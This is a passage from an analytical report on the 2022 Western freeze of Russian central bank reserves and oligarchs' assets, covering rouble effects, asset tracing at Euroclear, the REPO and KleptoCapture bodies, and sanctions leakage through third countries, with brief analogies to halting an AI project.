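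The first two versions can both be mostly true. If only a few White House aides knew of a plan, the Treasury could not have vetted it, and Freeland could easily have had the same idea on her own. Fishman says Singh had long thought Biden's threat of "the most severe sanctions that have ever been imposed" could mean only a central bank freeze. So the idea probably existed in Washington before the war, but Yellen's consent, the allies' consent and the legal texts probably date from those four days.

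In 2022 the allies applied a known tool, under existing laws, to a much larger target. The United States had already sanctioned the central banks of Iran, Venezuela and North Korea. Stuart Levey, who led the US Treasury's financial campaign against Iran in the 2000s, told the Financial Times that his team had cut the path with machetes and that officials could now go down it very quickly. The allies would presumably have needed longer for a measure without precedent or a statute behind it. A joint halt of an AI project would be such a measure unless governments had passed the necessary laws beforehand.

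### Why surprise mattered

A central bank can sell a bond or move a deposit with an ordinary instruction to the institution that holds it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it had already moved many of its assets out of the United States, though it kept them in dollars, according to the officials on Monday's call. Fishman says it later exchanged most of its dollars for euros and gold. With a few weeks' warning in 2022, it could have made more changes like these, for instance by moving more of its reserves to China.

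The leaders announced the freeze on Saturday, before any ban was in force, which gave Russia some warning. US officials said the Russian central bank had been trying since then to bring assets home or move them to safe havens, and that the allies expected a great deal of money to leave on Monday morning. An EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow had begun placing orders. The bans had to be ready when the markets opened so that banks would not process those orders.

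The weekend made this possible. About 33 hours passed between the announcement and the opening of the London markets, and for most of that time Russia could place orders but had few ways to get them carried out. If the announcement had come on a Tuesday afternoon, Russia would have had a full working day in Asia and a morning in Europe to do so. The EU official said the Russians "didn't pick up on it until too late".

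Wally Adeyemo, Yellen's deputy, told the newspaper that the allies were also confident because Russia could not switch to another convertible currency. The governments behind the main ones were all taking part. A broad coalition can therefore risk giving a little more notice, since its target has fewer alternatives. Russia still had some, such as China and the gold in its own vaults.

Russia's misjudgement also helped. Fishman told the Wall Street Journal that the Kremlin probably thought its central bank was "too big to sanction" (Varadarajan 2022, *The West's Economic War Plan Against Russia*). Russia had therefore left about half its reserves within the allies' reach. Other governments have seen the freeze and are less likely to make the same mistake.

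Fishman argues that the allies might have had a much better chance of preventing the invasion if they had committed to the freeze in advance instead of keeping it secret, because a penalty Putin did not expect could not deter him. The American officials told Boak, however, that with warning Russia would have moved the money and the threat would have lost its force. Fishman also told Schneider he was not sure that better preparation would have changed Putin's mind, which weakens his case.

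### What made four days possible

Very few people had to agree on the outline. Seven leaders issued Saturday's statement, and a handful of ministers and aides did most of the bargaining. All 27 EU governments still had to adopt the ban, but they did so within about a day.

Agreement was also easier because the freeze cost Europe little at first. Shahin Vallée, an economist at the German Council on Foreign Relations, made this point in *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow*, published by OMFIF, a research group on central banking. The freeze did not block payments for Russian gas, as a full SWIFT ban would have. In Vallée's view, Europe's reluctance to impose that ban led the allies to a far stronger sanction.

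The war itself also made governments willing to go further. Fishman told Schneider that before the invasion, governments had considered the freeze too radical even to discuss. A senior State Department official told the Financial Times that the horror of the invasion and the attacks on civilians "really unlocked our ability to take further steps". Boak's sources said much the same about the pictures of the bombing. An emergency without such pictures, like a warning from experts about an AI system that has not yet hurt anyone, might not change minds in a weekend.

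The ban was easy to carry out because, according to Vallée, most of the assets abroad were held by large financial institutions acting as the central bank's agents. These institutions depend on their licences and have learned to fear sanctions law. US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas about $9 billion for violations, and New York's regulator threatened to withdraw its licence. Governments could therefore publish a rule and expect such firms to comply within hours, without sending inspectors.

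The reserves also existed only as entries in those institutions' books. Russia's central bank could move them only by asking a custodian to change an entry, so the freeze was complete once the custodians had to refuse. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy its model weights without asking anyone. A data centre that rents out chips is more like a custodian, because its owner can cut off the developer's access.

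### The rouble's fall and recovery

The rouble fell as soon as trading resumed on Monday. It lost as much as 41 per cent against the dollar at its lowest point, according to *As Russia’s economy is hit by ‘financial war’* (Meyer, 2022). *Plunging ruble sends Russians scrambling to withdraw their cash from banks* (Kahn, 2022) put the fall at almost 30 per cent. The figures presumably differ because the price was moving so fast. The freeze did not cause all of the fall, since the leaders had announced the SWIFT disconnections in the same statement. The rouble had also dropped by 15 per cent before the statement, according to Saturday's White House call.

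After the annexation of Crimea, the central bank had spent $130 billion of its reserves to steady the currency, according to Fortune (2022). This time it had to use other means, raising its key interest rate from 9.5 to 20 per cent, the highest in almost two decades, and ordering exporters to sell 80 per cent of their foreign currency. It also forbade foreigners to sell Russian securities, and the stock exchange stayed closed. *The sanctions against Russia went from toothless to devastating overnight* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) describes Russians queuing at banks to withdraw their savings. Some of Biden's aides briefly worried that they had gone too far and that the damage would spread to Europe, according to The Japan Times.

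Within five weeks the rouble had regained much of its lost value, the Financial Times reported on 7 April. The reserves were still frozen, but Russia had found another source of foreign currency in its exporters. When a Russian oil company sells its dollars for roubles, it supports the rouble just as the central bank would by selling reserves. The ban on transactions with the central bank was still in force more than four years later, according to OFAC guidance (2026).

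In March, Vallée thought the freeze could set off a crippling financial crisis in Russia, but that it would matter less if oil and gas kept bringing in about $20 billion a month. Russia kept earning heavily from energy, and Fishman puts its income from oil exports in 2022 at $220 billion, almost as much hard currency as the allies had frozen.

Ferrari Minesso and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in their model of the world economy. A freeze makes the sanctioned country poorer and its currency cheaper. The cheaper currency makes its exports more competitive, which helps it recover. The recovery in the model is weaker when the sanctioning country also restricts those exports, which the allies at first did not do for oil and gas.

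## Finding the reserves and the oligarchs' assets

The EU blocked the Russian central bank's reserves on 28 February 2022 but could not say how much it had blocked until May 2023. The delay did little harm to the freeze because the institutions holding the money knew whose it was. The property of sanctioned businesspeople was harder to reach because much of it was held through companies, trusts and relatives.

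### How much of the reserves the coalition reached

Russia's reserves peaked at $643.2 billion on 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Has Found No Place Yet to Invest Reserves After Sanctions* (2022). Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share* (2022) summarises the central bank's annual report, which gives the composition of the reserves at the start of 2022. The last column of the table applies those shares to the February total, so the amounts are approximate.

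| Part of the reserves | Share on 1 January 2022 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 21.5% | $138 billion |
| Yuan | 17.1% | $110 billion |
| Euros | 33.9% | $218 billion |
| US dollars | 10.9% | $70 billion |
| Other currencies | 16.6% | $107 billion |

About $248 billion of the reserves was in gold and yuan, which the coalition could not reach because China had not joined the sanctions and the gold was in Russia. The other $395 billion or so was mostly in the currencies of coalition members. The coalition froze about $300 billion, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Joint Statement* (2022). That was about 47 per cent of all the reserves, or three quarters of the part not held in gold or yuan. Russian officials also said they had lost the use of about half.

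Part of the remaining gap of $95 billion is money that Russia kept in international monetary organisations, which no country would have counted as its own. This came to $30 billion in mid-2021, according to Graphic News' *Russische Zentralbank kann nicht auf Reserven zugreifen* (2022). Russia may also have kept euros or dollars with banks in third countries. Some of the gap may not be real, since the shares and the total come from different dates.

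Russia had prepared mainly for American sanctions. During 2021 it cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 21.2 to 10.9 per cent and put more into euros and yuan. Moving reserves into euros would have protected them if the United States had acted alone, but not once the EU joined in. In April 2022 Russia had still not found anywhere to invest new reserves, because the few countries that issue easily traded reserve currencies were the ones that had sanctioned it.

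The United States could not have frozen much on its own territory. *Russia's Frozen Assets* (Giumelli, 2026) reports that only about $5 billion of the central bank's assets is there, less than 2 per cent of the frozen total. Most of Russia's dollars must have been with institutions elsewhere, but the United States could still have made them hard to spend through its control over dollar payments.

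### Why most of the money was in Brussels

Caprile and colleagues put the frozen reserves in the EU and the other G7 countries at €260 billion, of which €210 billion is in the EU. Published totals often confuse euros with dollars. Brzozowski's *EU Proposes Options To Seize Frozen Russian Assets, But Legal Concerns Remain* reports that Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2022 that "we" had blocked €300 billion. But €260 billion is about $300 billion at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026).

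Most of the EU's share was at Euroclear, the central securities depository in Brussels. Mind's *EU has frozen 200 billion euros of Russian central bank funds* cites Belgian government figures from 2023 that put the blocked Russian assets at Euroclear at €196.6 billion. Of that, €180 billion belonged to the central bank, about 86 per cent of the EU total. A central bank can hold bonds from a dozen governments through one large depository, so it does not need an account in each country.

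This was hard to see in the figures available before the war. The mid-2021 data that Graphic News used placed $315 billion of the reserves in the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Austria and Canada. Belgium was not on the list, so a government that planned its freeze from it would have missed the most important country. The data presumably recorded who had issued the bonds or taken the deposits, whereas a freeze has to bind the institution that keeps the account.

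Most of the bonds have since matured, and up to 90 per cent of the assets are now cash. Russia's central bank cannot give instructions for the cash, so Euroclear has to keep it, and Belgian law requires Euroclear to place it with the Belgian central bank. At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). They earned €2.3 billion in interest in those six months, and a large part of the profit goes to the EU for Ukraine.

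Having so much in one place made the freeze simple to carry out, but it left Euroclear with most of the legal trouble. The Russian central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for $235 billion. The court found for the central bank in May 2026, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July. Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction, and EU law does not recognise such judgments. Belgium worried that it would have to pay if something went wrong, and this became the main obstacle to lending the reserves to Ukraine.

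The freeze on private Russian investors' assets has held up less well than the freeze on the reserves. Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, said in November 2026 that Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad, Xinhua reported. One method was substitute bonds, which Russian companies issue at home to replace foreign bonds that their Russian holders cannot use. Investors can then recover the bonds' value in Russia while the originals stay frozen. Nabiullina had an interest in saying that the problem was nearly over, but the method is plausible. It would not work for the reserves, because most of them were claims on foreign governments.

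### The ban came before the count

The EU ban applied immediately to every custodian in the EU, including any with a Russian central bank account that officials didn't know about, so governments did not have to find the money first.

The ban was less clear when someone else acted for the central bank. The European Commission's *Central Bank of Russia* (2023), a set of answers for companies, gave no examples of who that might be and left companies to judge each case. They could look at who owned the customer, what the transaction was for and whether the customer had acted for the central bank before. The ban also did not apply to the Russian subsidiaries of EU companies, although a parent company could not use its subsidiary to get round it.

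Officials needed a total once they wanted to use the money. In February 2023 the EU's lawyers advised that the EU could invest the assets and give the proceeds to Ukraine, but that it first had to know how much there was. According to Bloomberg's *EU urged to make banks report size of frozen Russian assets* (2023), officials thought they could locate some $258 billion, an estimate based on the Russian central bank's report. EU states had so far reported only €33.8 billion, about a seventh of that.

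Ukrainska Pravda's *EU have not yet found €300 billion worth of assets* (2023) cites an unnamed source who suggested that Russia's management of its foreign assets was more complex than officials had thought, and that some of the money was probably in private banks that were not yet cooperating with the authorities. That may have been true of a small part of the money, but most of it turned out to be at a single depository in Brussels, so the main problem was probably that nobody had been required to report it.

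The EU introduced that duty in its tenth sanctions package, on 25 February 2023. It covered banks, insurers, securities depositories and the EU's own central banks, according to the law firm Harneys' note *New general reporting obligations introduced as part of the 10th package* (2023). These institutions had to report to their national authority and the Commission at the same time. The first reports were due within two weeks of 26 April, with updates every three months.

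On 25 May, Commission spokesman Christian Wigand told reporters that member states had reported more than €200 billion. Bloomberg Law's *EU Blocks More Than €200 Billion in Russian Central Bank Assets* (2023) attributes this figure to the new duty. The known total had grown about sixfold in little more than three months, although the ban had not changed. If the EU had written the duty into the original ban, it could probably have had the figure by the summer of 2022.

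Wigand would not give a breakdown by country and referred journalists to the member states, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Most of those states have not been forthcoming. In autumn 2025 the broadcaster Euronews asked nine countries, not including Belgium, how much they held. The Geopost's *Where are Russia’s immobilised assets?* (2025) reprints the results:

| Country | Its answer | Other figures in circulation |
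|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7.45 billion francs (about €8 billion), in commercial banks | None given |
| Luxembourg | Less than €10,000 | €10–20 billion |
| France | Declined to give a figure | €22.8 billion, from a former finance minister |
| Japan | Does not disclose it | €25–30 billion; Belgium's prime minister says €50 billion |
| Germany | Cannot disclose it under data protection and sanctions law | A limited share |
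| United States | No reply | About $5 billion |
| United Kingdom | Declined to give a separate figure for state assets | None given |
| Canada | No separate figure for state assets | None given |
| Australia | No breakdown | A small amount |

Luxembourg's answer is the most striking, because even the lower estimate, which Caprile and her colleagues had used to be cautious, is a million times the amount its ministers gave. The ministers may have counted only assets in the central bank's own name. Either way, outside estimates for individual countries deserve little trust.

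The missing figures seem to hinder the public and allied governments more than they hinder Russia. Some people defend the secrecy by arguing that Russia might retaliate against Western companies still operating there. Szymon Zaręba of the Polish Institute of International Affairs, who tried to trace the assets himself, told Euronews that this makes no sense because Russia knows exactly where it put its money, and he seems right.

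### Two task forces without the power to freeze

The coalition had told banks to block one central bank, but for the oligarchs each government had to list people by name. Companies then had to check whether any of their customers or assets belonged to someone on the list.

Two bodies were meant to help find the assets. Ministers launched the Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) Task Force in mid-March 2022, less than three weeks after Western leaders had promised a transatlantic group. Seventeen ministers and commissioners signed its founding text, which is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs Task Force Ministerial Joint Statement*. They came from the G7 countries, Australia and the European Commission, and were responsible for finance, justice, home affairs or trade. Switzerland was not a member, and Belgium, Cyprus and Luxembourg took part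 only through the Commission.

The Commission set up the other body, the "Freeze and Seize" Task Force, in the same month. It brought together contact points from the member states, Europol (the EU police agency) and Eurojust (the agency through which national prosecutors cooperate). The Commission also used it to work with REPO.

The two task forces could pass on information, for example that a company registered in one country belonged to a man whom another had just sanctioned, but they could not freeze assets themselves. In the United States the Treasury adds a person to the sanctions list, and in the EU the Council does. A bank then blocks the person's account and informs its national authority, which in some countries, such as Austria and Ireland, is the central bank. For a yacht or a house, a national authority may have to detain the vessel or mark the land register.

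REPO held six multilateral meetings in its first year, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Statement from the REPO Task Force* (2023). Between meetings, members shared financial intelligence and investigated cases together. They also consulted registers of bank accounts and of beneficial owners (the people who really own or profit from a company) "where available". Members without such registers had to rely on banks, tips and older police files.

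The EU meanwhile gave banks and owners more to report:

- By 27 May 2022, banks had to list deposits above €100,000 belonging to Russian nationals, residents and companies, under a provision that Better Regulation reproduces.
- Listed persons must declare what they own in the EU within six weeks, as Global Sanctions' *EU Reporting* notes.
- Since May 2024, EU companies more than 40 per cent Russian-owned have had to report transfers of over €100,000 out of the EU, according to JD Supra's *New EU sanctions reporting obligations*.

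The deposit lists and transfer reports cover many people who are not under sanctions. Officials evidently found that searching only for the names of sanctioned people missed too much.

### What the $58 billion includes

REPO announced in June 2022, after about 100 days, that its members had blocked more than $30 billion of sanctioned Russians' assets. In March 2023 it reported a total of more than $58 billion. Both figures cover financial accounts and "economic resources", a legal term for property that someone could turn into money, such as houses, ships and company shares. They exclude the central bank's reserves.

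Some of the near doubling probably reflected progress in tracing. But governments also added many people to their sanctions lists in those nine months, which added assets to the total that a bank might have recognised in minutes. REPO did not separate the two effects. It also did not publish amounts for each member or explain how it avoided counting the same holding twice when two countries had blocked it.

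The values are uncertain too, because shares and houses change in price. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/426* (2023) requires companies to report a frozen asset's value on the day of the freeze as well as its current value.

REPO gave no estimate of everything sanctioned Russians own in its members' territory, which is a larger problem for measuring coverage. We can calculate that the coalition froze about half of the Russian central bank's reserves because the bank had published its total reserves before the war. Oligarchs don't publish their total assets, so $58 billion could be most of their property abroad or a small part of it.

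The results of the search were uneven across the EU. By July 2022 the EU had frozen €13.8 billion belonging to oligarchs and other sanctioned parties, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU has frozen 13.8bn of Russian assets over war* (2022). Five member states accounted for more than €12 billion of it, and the other 22 for less than €1.8 billion. Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, said he had to keep persuading the others to do the same. Those countries may have been slow, but rich Russians also preferred to keep their assets in some countries rather than others, and we can't tell from the figures how much each factor mattered.

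The total had reached €19 billion by November 2022 and €24.1 billion by May 2023, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Bloomberg* (2023). The United Kingdom alone later reported a larger amount, £28.7 billion by May 2025. The British figure excludes the Russian state's reserves, though newspapers often assume it includes them.

### How an owner disappears on paper

Andrey Melnichenko built up the fertiliser producer EuroChem and the coal company SUEK, and held them through a trust. In a trust, a trustee legally owns the assets and manages them for someone else, the beneficiary. Reuters reported in June 2022 that Melnichenko had stopped being the beneficiary on 8 March and that his wife, Aleksandra, had taken his place. The EU sanctioned him on 9 March.

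The companies could now argue that they no longer belonged to a listed person. The EU responded by listing Aleksandra Melnichenko on 3 June, and the Council's published reasons mention that she had replaced her husband as the trust's beneficiary. The listing came 87 days after that change, which had taken effect in one day. Both Melnichenkos have contested their listings in the EU's courts.

The date of the change matters because a freeze does not apply before the listing. A transfer on 8 March could be lawful even if the same transfer would have broken the rules on 10 March. The 2023 regulation partly addresses this by requiring anyone who knows of a listed person's assets in the EU that moved in the two weeks before the listing to tell the national authority. Such a report does not reverse the transfer, but it gives investigators a lead. Had the rule existed then, they might have learned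 of a change like Melnichenko's within weeks.

An owner can also keep a company from being blocked by reducing his stake below the ownership threshold. The United States automatically blocks a company if sanctioned persons together own at least half of it. In 2022 the EU's threshold was more than half. If a sanctioned man owns 60 per cent of a shipping company and gives a 20 per cent stake to his adult son, who is not sanctioned, he keeps 40 per cent and the American rule no longer blocks the company automatically.

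The EU rule also covers companies that a listed person controls by other means, such as the right to appoint the directors. It would still apply to the shipping company if the father went on running it, but someone would have to prove that he did. Trusts make the rule harder to apply, because a trustee may be free to decide how much each beneficiary receives, which leaves no fixed share to compare with the threshold.

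A simpler method is to use a nominee, a person who appears in the register as the owner but holds the asset for someone else. Eduard Khudainatov, a former head of the oil company Rosneft, claimed to own the *Amadea*, one of five yachts that REPO named in June 2022. American prosecutors argued that he was a nominee for Suleiman Kerimov, a billionaire under US sanctions. Fiji seized the yacht at America's request in May 2022, but a federal judge in New York did not reject Khudainatov's claim until March 2025. Shares in an offshore company are harder to find than a yacht, because investigators may not know that they exist.

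A data centre operator could face the same difficulty with a halt order. It could quickly close a named AI developer's account, but it might not notice if the developer rented chips through a new company in a relative's name. The order would therefore work much better if operators already had to know who their customers really were.

### Why governments confiscated so little

By March 2023, a year after its launch, REPO could report the first forfeiture of a sanctioned Russian's assets, worth $5.4 million, or less than one ten-thousandth of the $58 billion its members had frozen. The money had belonged to Konstantin Malofeyev, a businessman whom American prosecutors had charged with violating sanctions.

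The charge was essential because prosecutors generally have to prove an offence and connect the asset to it before they can take property permanently. A freeze requires only that the government list the owner, which it can do for supporting or profiting from the Russian state, without showing that the person committed a crime. If an oligarch bought a villa with legally earned money in 2010 and did nothing with it after being listed, prosecutors have no offence to connect to it.

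Evading the freeze can be the offence needed for confiscation, but in July 2022 evasion was not yet a crime in every EU country, so the same transfer to a relative could lead to confiscation in one member state and not in another. Even where evasion was a crime, prosecutors first had to trace ownership through the trusts and nominees, this time with evidence good enough for a court.

Some governments doubted that they should go further. Switzerland said in February 2023 that confiscation would be illegal, according to Central Banking's *EU countries must report Bank of Russia assets, Commission says*. The Commission had set out legal options in November 2022, but Euromaidan Press' *What EU should do to track Russian assets and seize them* says the EU's efforts soon became "bogged down in legal uncertainty".

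The Biden administration told a REPO meeting in 2022 about its proposals to speed up forfeiture and to let prosecutors take property used to help evade sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Readout of Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) Task Force Deputies Meeting*. Another proposal would have made it easier to enforce foreign forfeiture judgments in American courts, which would have helped when the assets were in one country and the evidence was in another.

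The amount confiscated is a poor measure of whether the freezes worked, though, because a sanctioned owner who cannot sell his shares or collect the dividends has lost the use of them even if he still owns them. The low figure mattered more to Ukraine, which had hoped for the money.

### The end of KleptoCapture

The United States had a third body, KleptoCapture, which could prosecute. The Justice Department set it up on 2 March 2022 to enforce the sanctions and pursue the property of people who evaded them. KleptoCapture brought the case over the *Amadea*. By February 2024, by the department's own count, it had charged more than 70 people and had seized, restrained or won judgments to forfeit nearly $700 million in assets.

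The specialist team that looked for hidden owners and took them to court lasted less than three years. Attorney General Pam Bondi closed it on 5 February 2025, in a memorandum that moved the Justice Department's resources to drug cartels and international criminal gangs. The closure removed nobody from the sanctions list, and American banks still had to keep the accounts blocked because that duty comes from the Treasury's orders.

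REPO had depended on its members' investigators, so it presumably lost much of its American support too. It was still tracing state assets in September 2023, when Axios reported REPO's figure of about $5 billion in American banks, but it appears not to have updated its total for private assets since March 2023. The EU relies less on such groups than it did in 2022, because its reporting rules require companies to supply the information even if no task force asks for it.

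## How much leaked through third countries

Russia could not move money out of a frozen bank account, but it could look elsewhere for microchips that a company stopped selling it. The coalition's export controls cut direct sales of the banned goods by well over half. Published estimates of how much of this lost trade then reached Russia by other routes range from less than 10 per cent to more than 100 per cent, mainly because they count different things. The most detailed customs data suggest that by 2023, Western goods sold through third countries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct sales of industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and Chinese and other brands from outside the coalition had replaced another quarter.

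### What the coalition banned

Funke and Wende (2025) list semiconductors, communications equipment, precision instruments and transport equipment among the targets of the allied controls. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov explain in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024) that the EU also banned sales of arms, quantum computing technology, aircraft, certain chemicals, oil-industry equipment and luxury goods. The EU had most of these bans in place by mid-March 2022. By December the bans affected 2,182 product lines, about 40 per cent of those in the international customs classification.

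Many bans covered only some goods within a product category. The EU banned champagne but not prosecco, and most clothing only above €300 an item. Companies could also finish deliveries under older contracts, sometimes into the following year. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Trade Sanctions against Russia* that the bans covered 33 per cent of Russia's pre-2022 imports by value. Most of the bans fell on a few high-tech categories, but at least as much trade in those categories stayed legal as was banned. The allies' lists also differed a good deal, despite efforts to coordinate. A new European machine in a Moscow factory therefore did not prove that anyone had broken the rules.

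The EU treats 50 product lines as high-priority items because Russia uses them in weapons. They include microelectronics, navigation equipment and digital cameras, as Ito notes in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (2026). Researchers call much the same list "battlefield goods".

### Lawful trade, rerouting and false declarations

People often use the word "evasion" for different things. One is lawful trade by states that never joined the sanctions, such as China, whose exports of heavy lorries to Russia rose markedly in 2022. Another is rerouting, in which traders in a third country resell the coalition's goods to Russia, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge.

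A false customs declaration lists the wrong product or destination. It can be part of rerouting, for example when the papers list Kyrgyzstan as the destination of goods that never leave Russia.

The largest lawful trade was in oil. An EU embargo on Russian seaborne crude and a G7 price cap both took effect in December 2022. Under the cap, coalition companies could still ship and insure Russian crude for third countries if the buyer paid no more than a set price. Russia largely redirected its shipments to other markets, according to a 2023 study by Babina and others that Chupilkin and colleagues cite. India and China joined neither measure, so they could lawfully buy the oil. These purchases helped determine how much money Russia had, whereas the studies of rerouting measure what Russia could buy with that money.

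### The leakage rate

To compare estimates, we need a common measure. The leakage rate is the rise in indirect supply divided by the fall in direct supply.

Suppose coalition companies sell Russia 100 machines a year and traders in third countries sell it another 5. After a ban, direct sales fall to 30 and indirect sales rise to 26. Indirect supply has risen by 21 and direct supply has fallen by 70, so the leakage rate is 21/70, or 30 per cent. Russia now gets 56 machines instead of 105, a loss of nearly half its supply.

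Suppose that a Chinese company also sells Russia 28 more of its own machines than before. If we count those too, the rate becomes 49/70, or 70 per cent. Both figures are correct. The lower one measures how well the coalition controls its own goods, and the higher one measures how far Russia has made up for losing them.

### How researchers detect rerouting

Customs forms don't record whether a shipment to Armenia will end up in Russia, so researchers have to infer it. One way is to compare sanctioned with unsanctioned goods. EU exports to Armenia might have grown after March 2022 for innocent reasons, such as the arrival of many Russian emigrants, but these should affect most goods alike. If exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia double while exports of other goods grow by half, sanctioned exports have grown by a third relative to other exports (2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33). If EU exports to the rest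 of the world show no such gap, traders are probably sending some of the sanctioned goods on to Russia.

Economists call this method triple differencing because it compares the periods before and after the sanctions, Armenia and other destinations, and sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. It measures only the extra growth in sanctioned goods, so it understates total rerouting if traders also reroute legal goods whose manufacturers have left Russia voluntarily.

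Another way to estimate the leakage is to compare exporters' and importers' records of the same trade. Importing countries normally report slightly higher values than exporting ones, because their figures include freight and insurance. For one line of vehicle parts, Chupilkin and colleagues found that Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded between 89 and 110 per cent of what the EU and the UK reported sending them from 2017 to 2021, but only 30 per cent in 2022. For one line of engine parts, the ratio dropped from 95 per cent in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2022. Shipments to both countries can cross Russia by land, and the missing goods presumably stayed there. The economists found no significant increase in missing goods in the EU's trade with India, which has no land border with Russia's customs union.

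The economists also checked whether exporters had relabelled banned goods as similar legal ones. The EU banned industrial X-ray machines, for example, but not dental ones. If relabelling had been widespread, exports of the legal goods to Russia's neighbours should have jumped. They rose somewhat, but real demand could explain that, and the economists concluded that mislabelling was not important overall.

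### Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, so goods move among the four countries with few checks. Chupilkin and his co-authors tracked monthly exports from the EU and the UK from January 2017 to December 2023. After the sanctions began, EU and UK exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 20 to 45 per cent more than exports of other goods. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to their other exports. Neither gap was growing before the war.

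After adjusting for inflation, Western exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose about $5 billion above their 2017–21 average. This increase was less than 10 per cent of the fall in direct sales to Russia. A little more than half of this trade probably never left Russia. The increase was still large for Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, whose extra imports from advanced economies in 2022, sanctioned or not, were equivalent to between 8 and 11 per cent of their GDP.

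The leakage rate also varied widely between products. It exceeded 50 per cent for more than 450 product lines and was around 60 per cent for printers and porcelain tableware. It was 45 per cent for cars with large engines, because exports to the three countries rose by $274 million while direct sales to Russia fell by $606 million.

For portable computers the rate was well over 100 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), exports of computers to the three countries rose from $28 million to $143 million, an increase more than twice the $49 million fall in direct sales to Russia. Some of those computers presumably stayed in Armenia and Kazakhstan, so a rate above 100 per cent doesn't prove that Russia got more computers than before. The 2023 version covered only the first year of the war and found about 230 product lines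 with rates above 50 per cent. That number nearly doubled with another year of data, probably in part because the routes had time to grow. The overall rate stayed below 10 per cent, including in the latest version, *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025).

### Western brands through any third country

The three countries were only one part of the trade. In *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024), the same three economists and Aleksandra Peeva analysed Russian customs records of individual imports, about 12 million for 2022 alone. Unlike trade statistics, these records name the brand and the selling company. The paper classes a brand as Western if traders in coalition countries supplied more than half of its sales to Russia before 2022, and as neutral otherwise. The table compares March–December 2021 with the same months of 2023, in billions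 of dollars.

| Goods | Western brands, sold directly | Western brands, through third countries | Leakage rate | Neutral brands | Further share replaced by neutral brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 62.2 → 15.3 | 2.7 → 12.0 | 20% | 41.1 → 51.9 | 23% |
| Industrial | 14.2 → 1.5 | 0.6 → 3.3 | 21% | 8.5 → 13.5 | 39% |
| Luxury | 28.7 → 8.5 | 0.9 → 5.7 | 24% | 32.9 → 26.0 | None |
| Not sanctioned | 25.6 → 13.4 | 1.3 → 4.3 | 25% | 36.7 → 35.1 | None |

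These leakage rates are about twice the figure for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The largest sellers were in China, Turkey, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Serbia. The data also include goods that never enter the coalition's territory, which EU export statistics omit. Before 2022, for example, a trading company in Ireland handled nearly all Russian sales of a major American electronics brand, although the products were made in China, India and Vietnam. After March 2022, traders in Hong Kong, the UAE and Turkey took over, and these sales rose to levels comparable with the brand's total before the invasion.

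The customs records do not properly cover trade inside Russia's customs union, so they miss most of the Western goods that came through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The true leakage rate for Western goods in 2023 was therefore probably somewhat above a fifth.

Traders rerouted unbanned goods through third countries about as much as banned ones. Many Western companies had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia, but traders supplied their products anyway. The share of sales through third countries rose by 44 percentage points for brands whose owners had withdrawn completely, but by only 21 points for those whose owners were stalling. Rerouting did not fully replace the lost direct sales, however, and imports of the withdrawn brands fell the most.

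### What the ifo Institute's factor of 50 compares

*Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey*, from the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, examined trade in goods that are critical to Russia's economy or important to its military industry. It found that in 2022 Armenia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey exported 50 times as much of these goods to Russia as they had exported of general goods to all destinations in 2019.

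The factor of fifty cannot apply to total values. Turkey alone exported well over $100 billion of goods in 2019, and fifty times that would be more than $5 trillion, nearly three times the size of Russia's economy. The factor presumably comes from a statistical comparison of averages or growth rates. It is not a leakage rate, because the two sides of the comparison differ in goods, destination and year, and neither includes the fall in direct sales to Russia. It does support the institute's conclusion that sanctions evasion was very likely.

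Other figures in the same release suggest that these routes played a smaller role. Countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, supplied 8 per cent of Russia's imports of militarily important goods after March 2022 and 3 per cent of its imports of economically critical goods. China supplied 51 per cent of the two categories combined. The institute thought circumvention through China was less widespread because Chinese companies were also making more of the goods themselves.

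Two later studies by ifo economists and others are easier to interpret. *Dodging Trade Sanctions* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to it after the war began. Some of those goods could have been made in the exporting countries. For Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan, however, Scheckenhofer and colleagues could identify re-exports, which are goods that leave a country much as they entered it. Re-exports were 8 percentage points more likely from these three countries than from neutral ones.

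According to Komersant Ukrainian's 2026 brief *Third countries as transit points*, 36 per cent of the EU's military goods that still reached Russia went through Turkey, 23 per cent through China, 16 per cent through Hong Kong and 10 per cent through the UAE. That leaves at most 15 per cent for Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and all other countries.

### Little rerouting and much substitution

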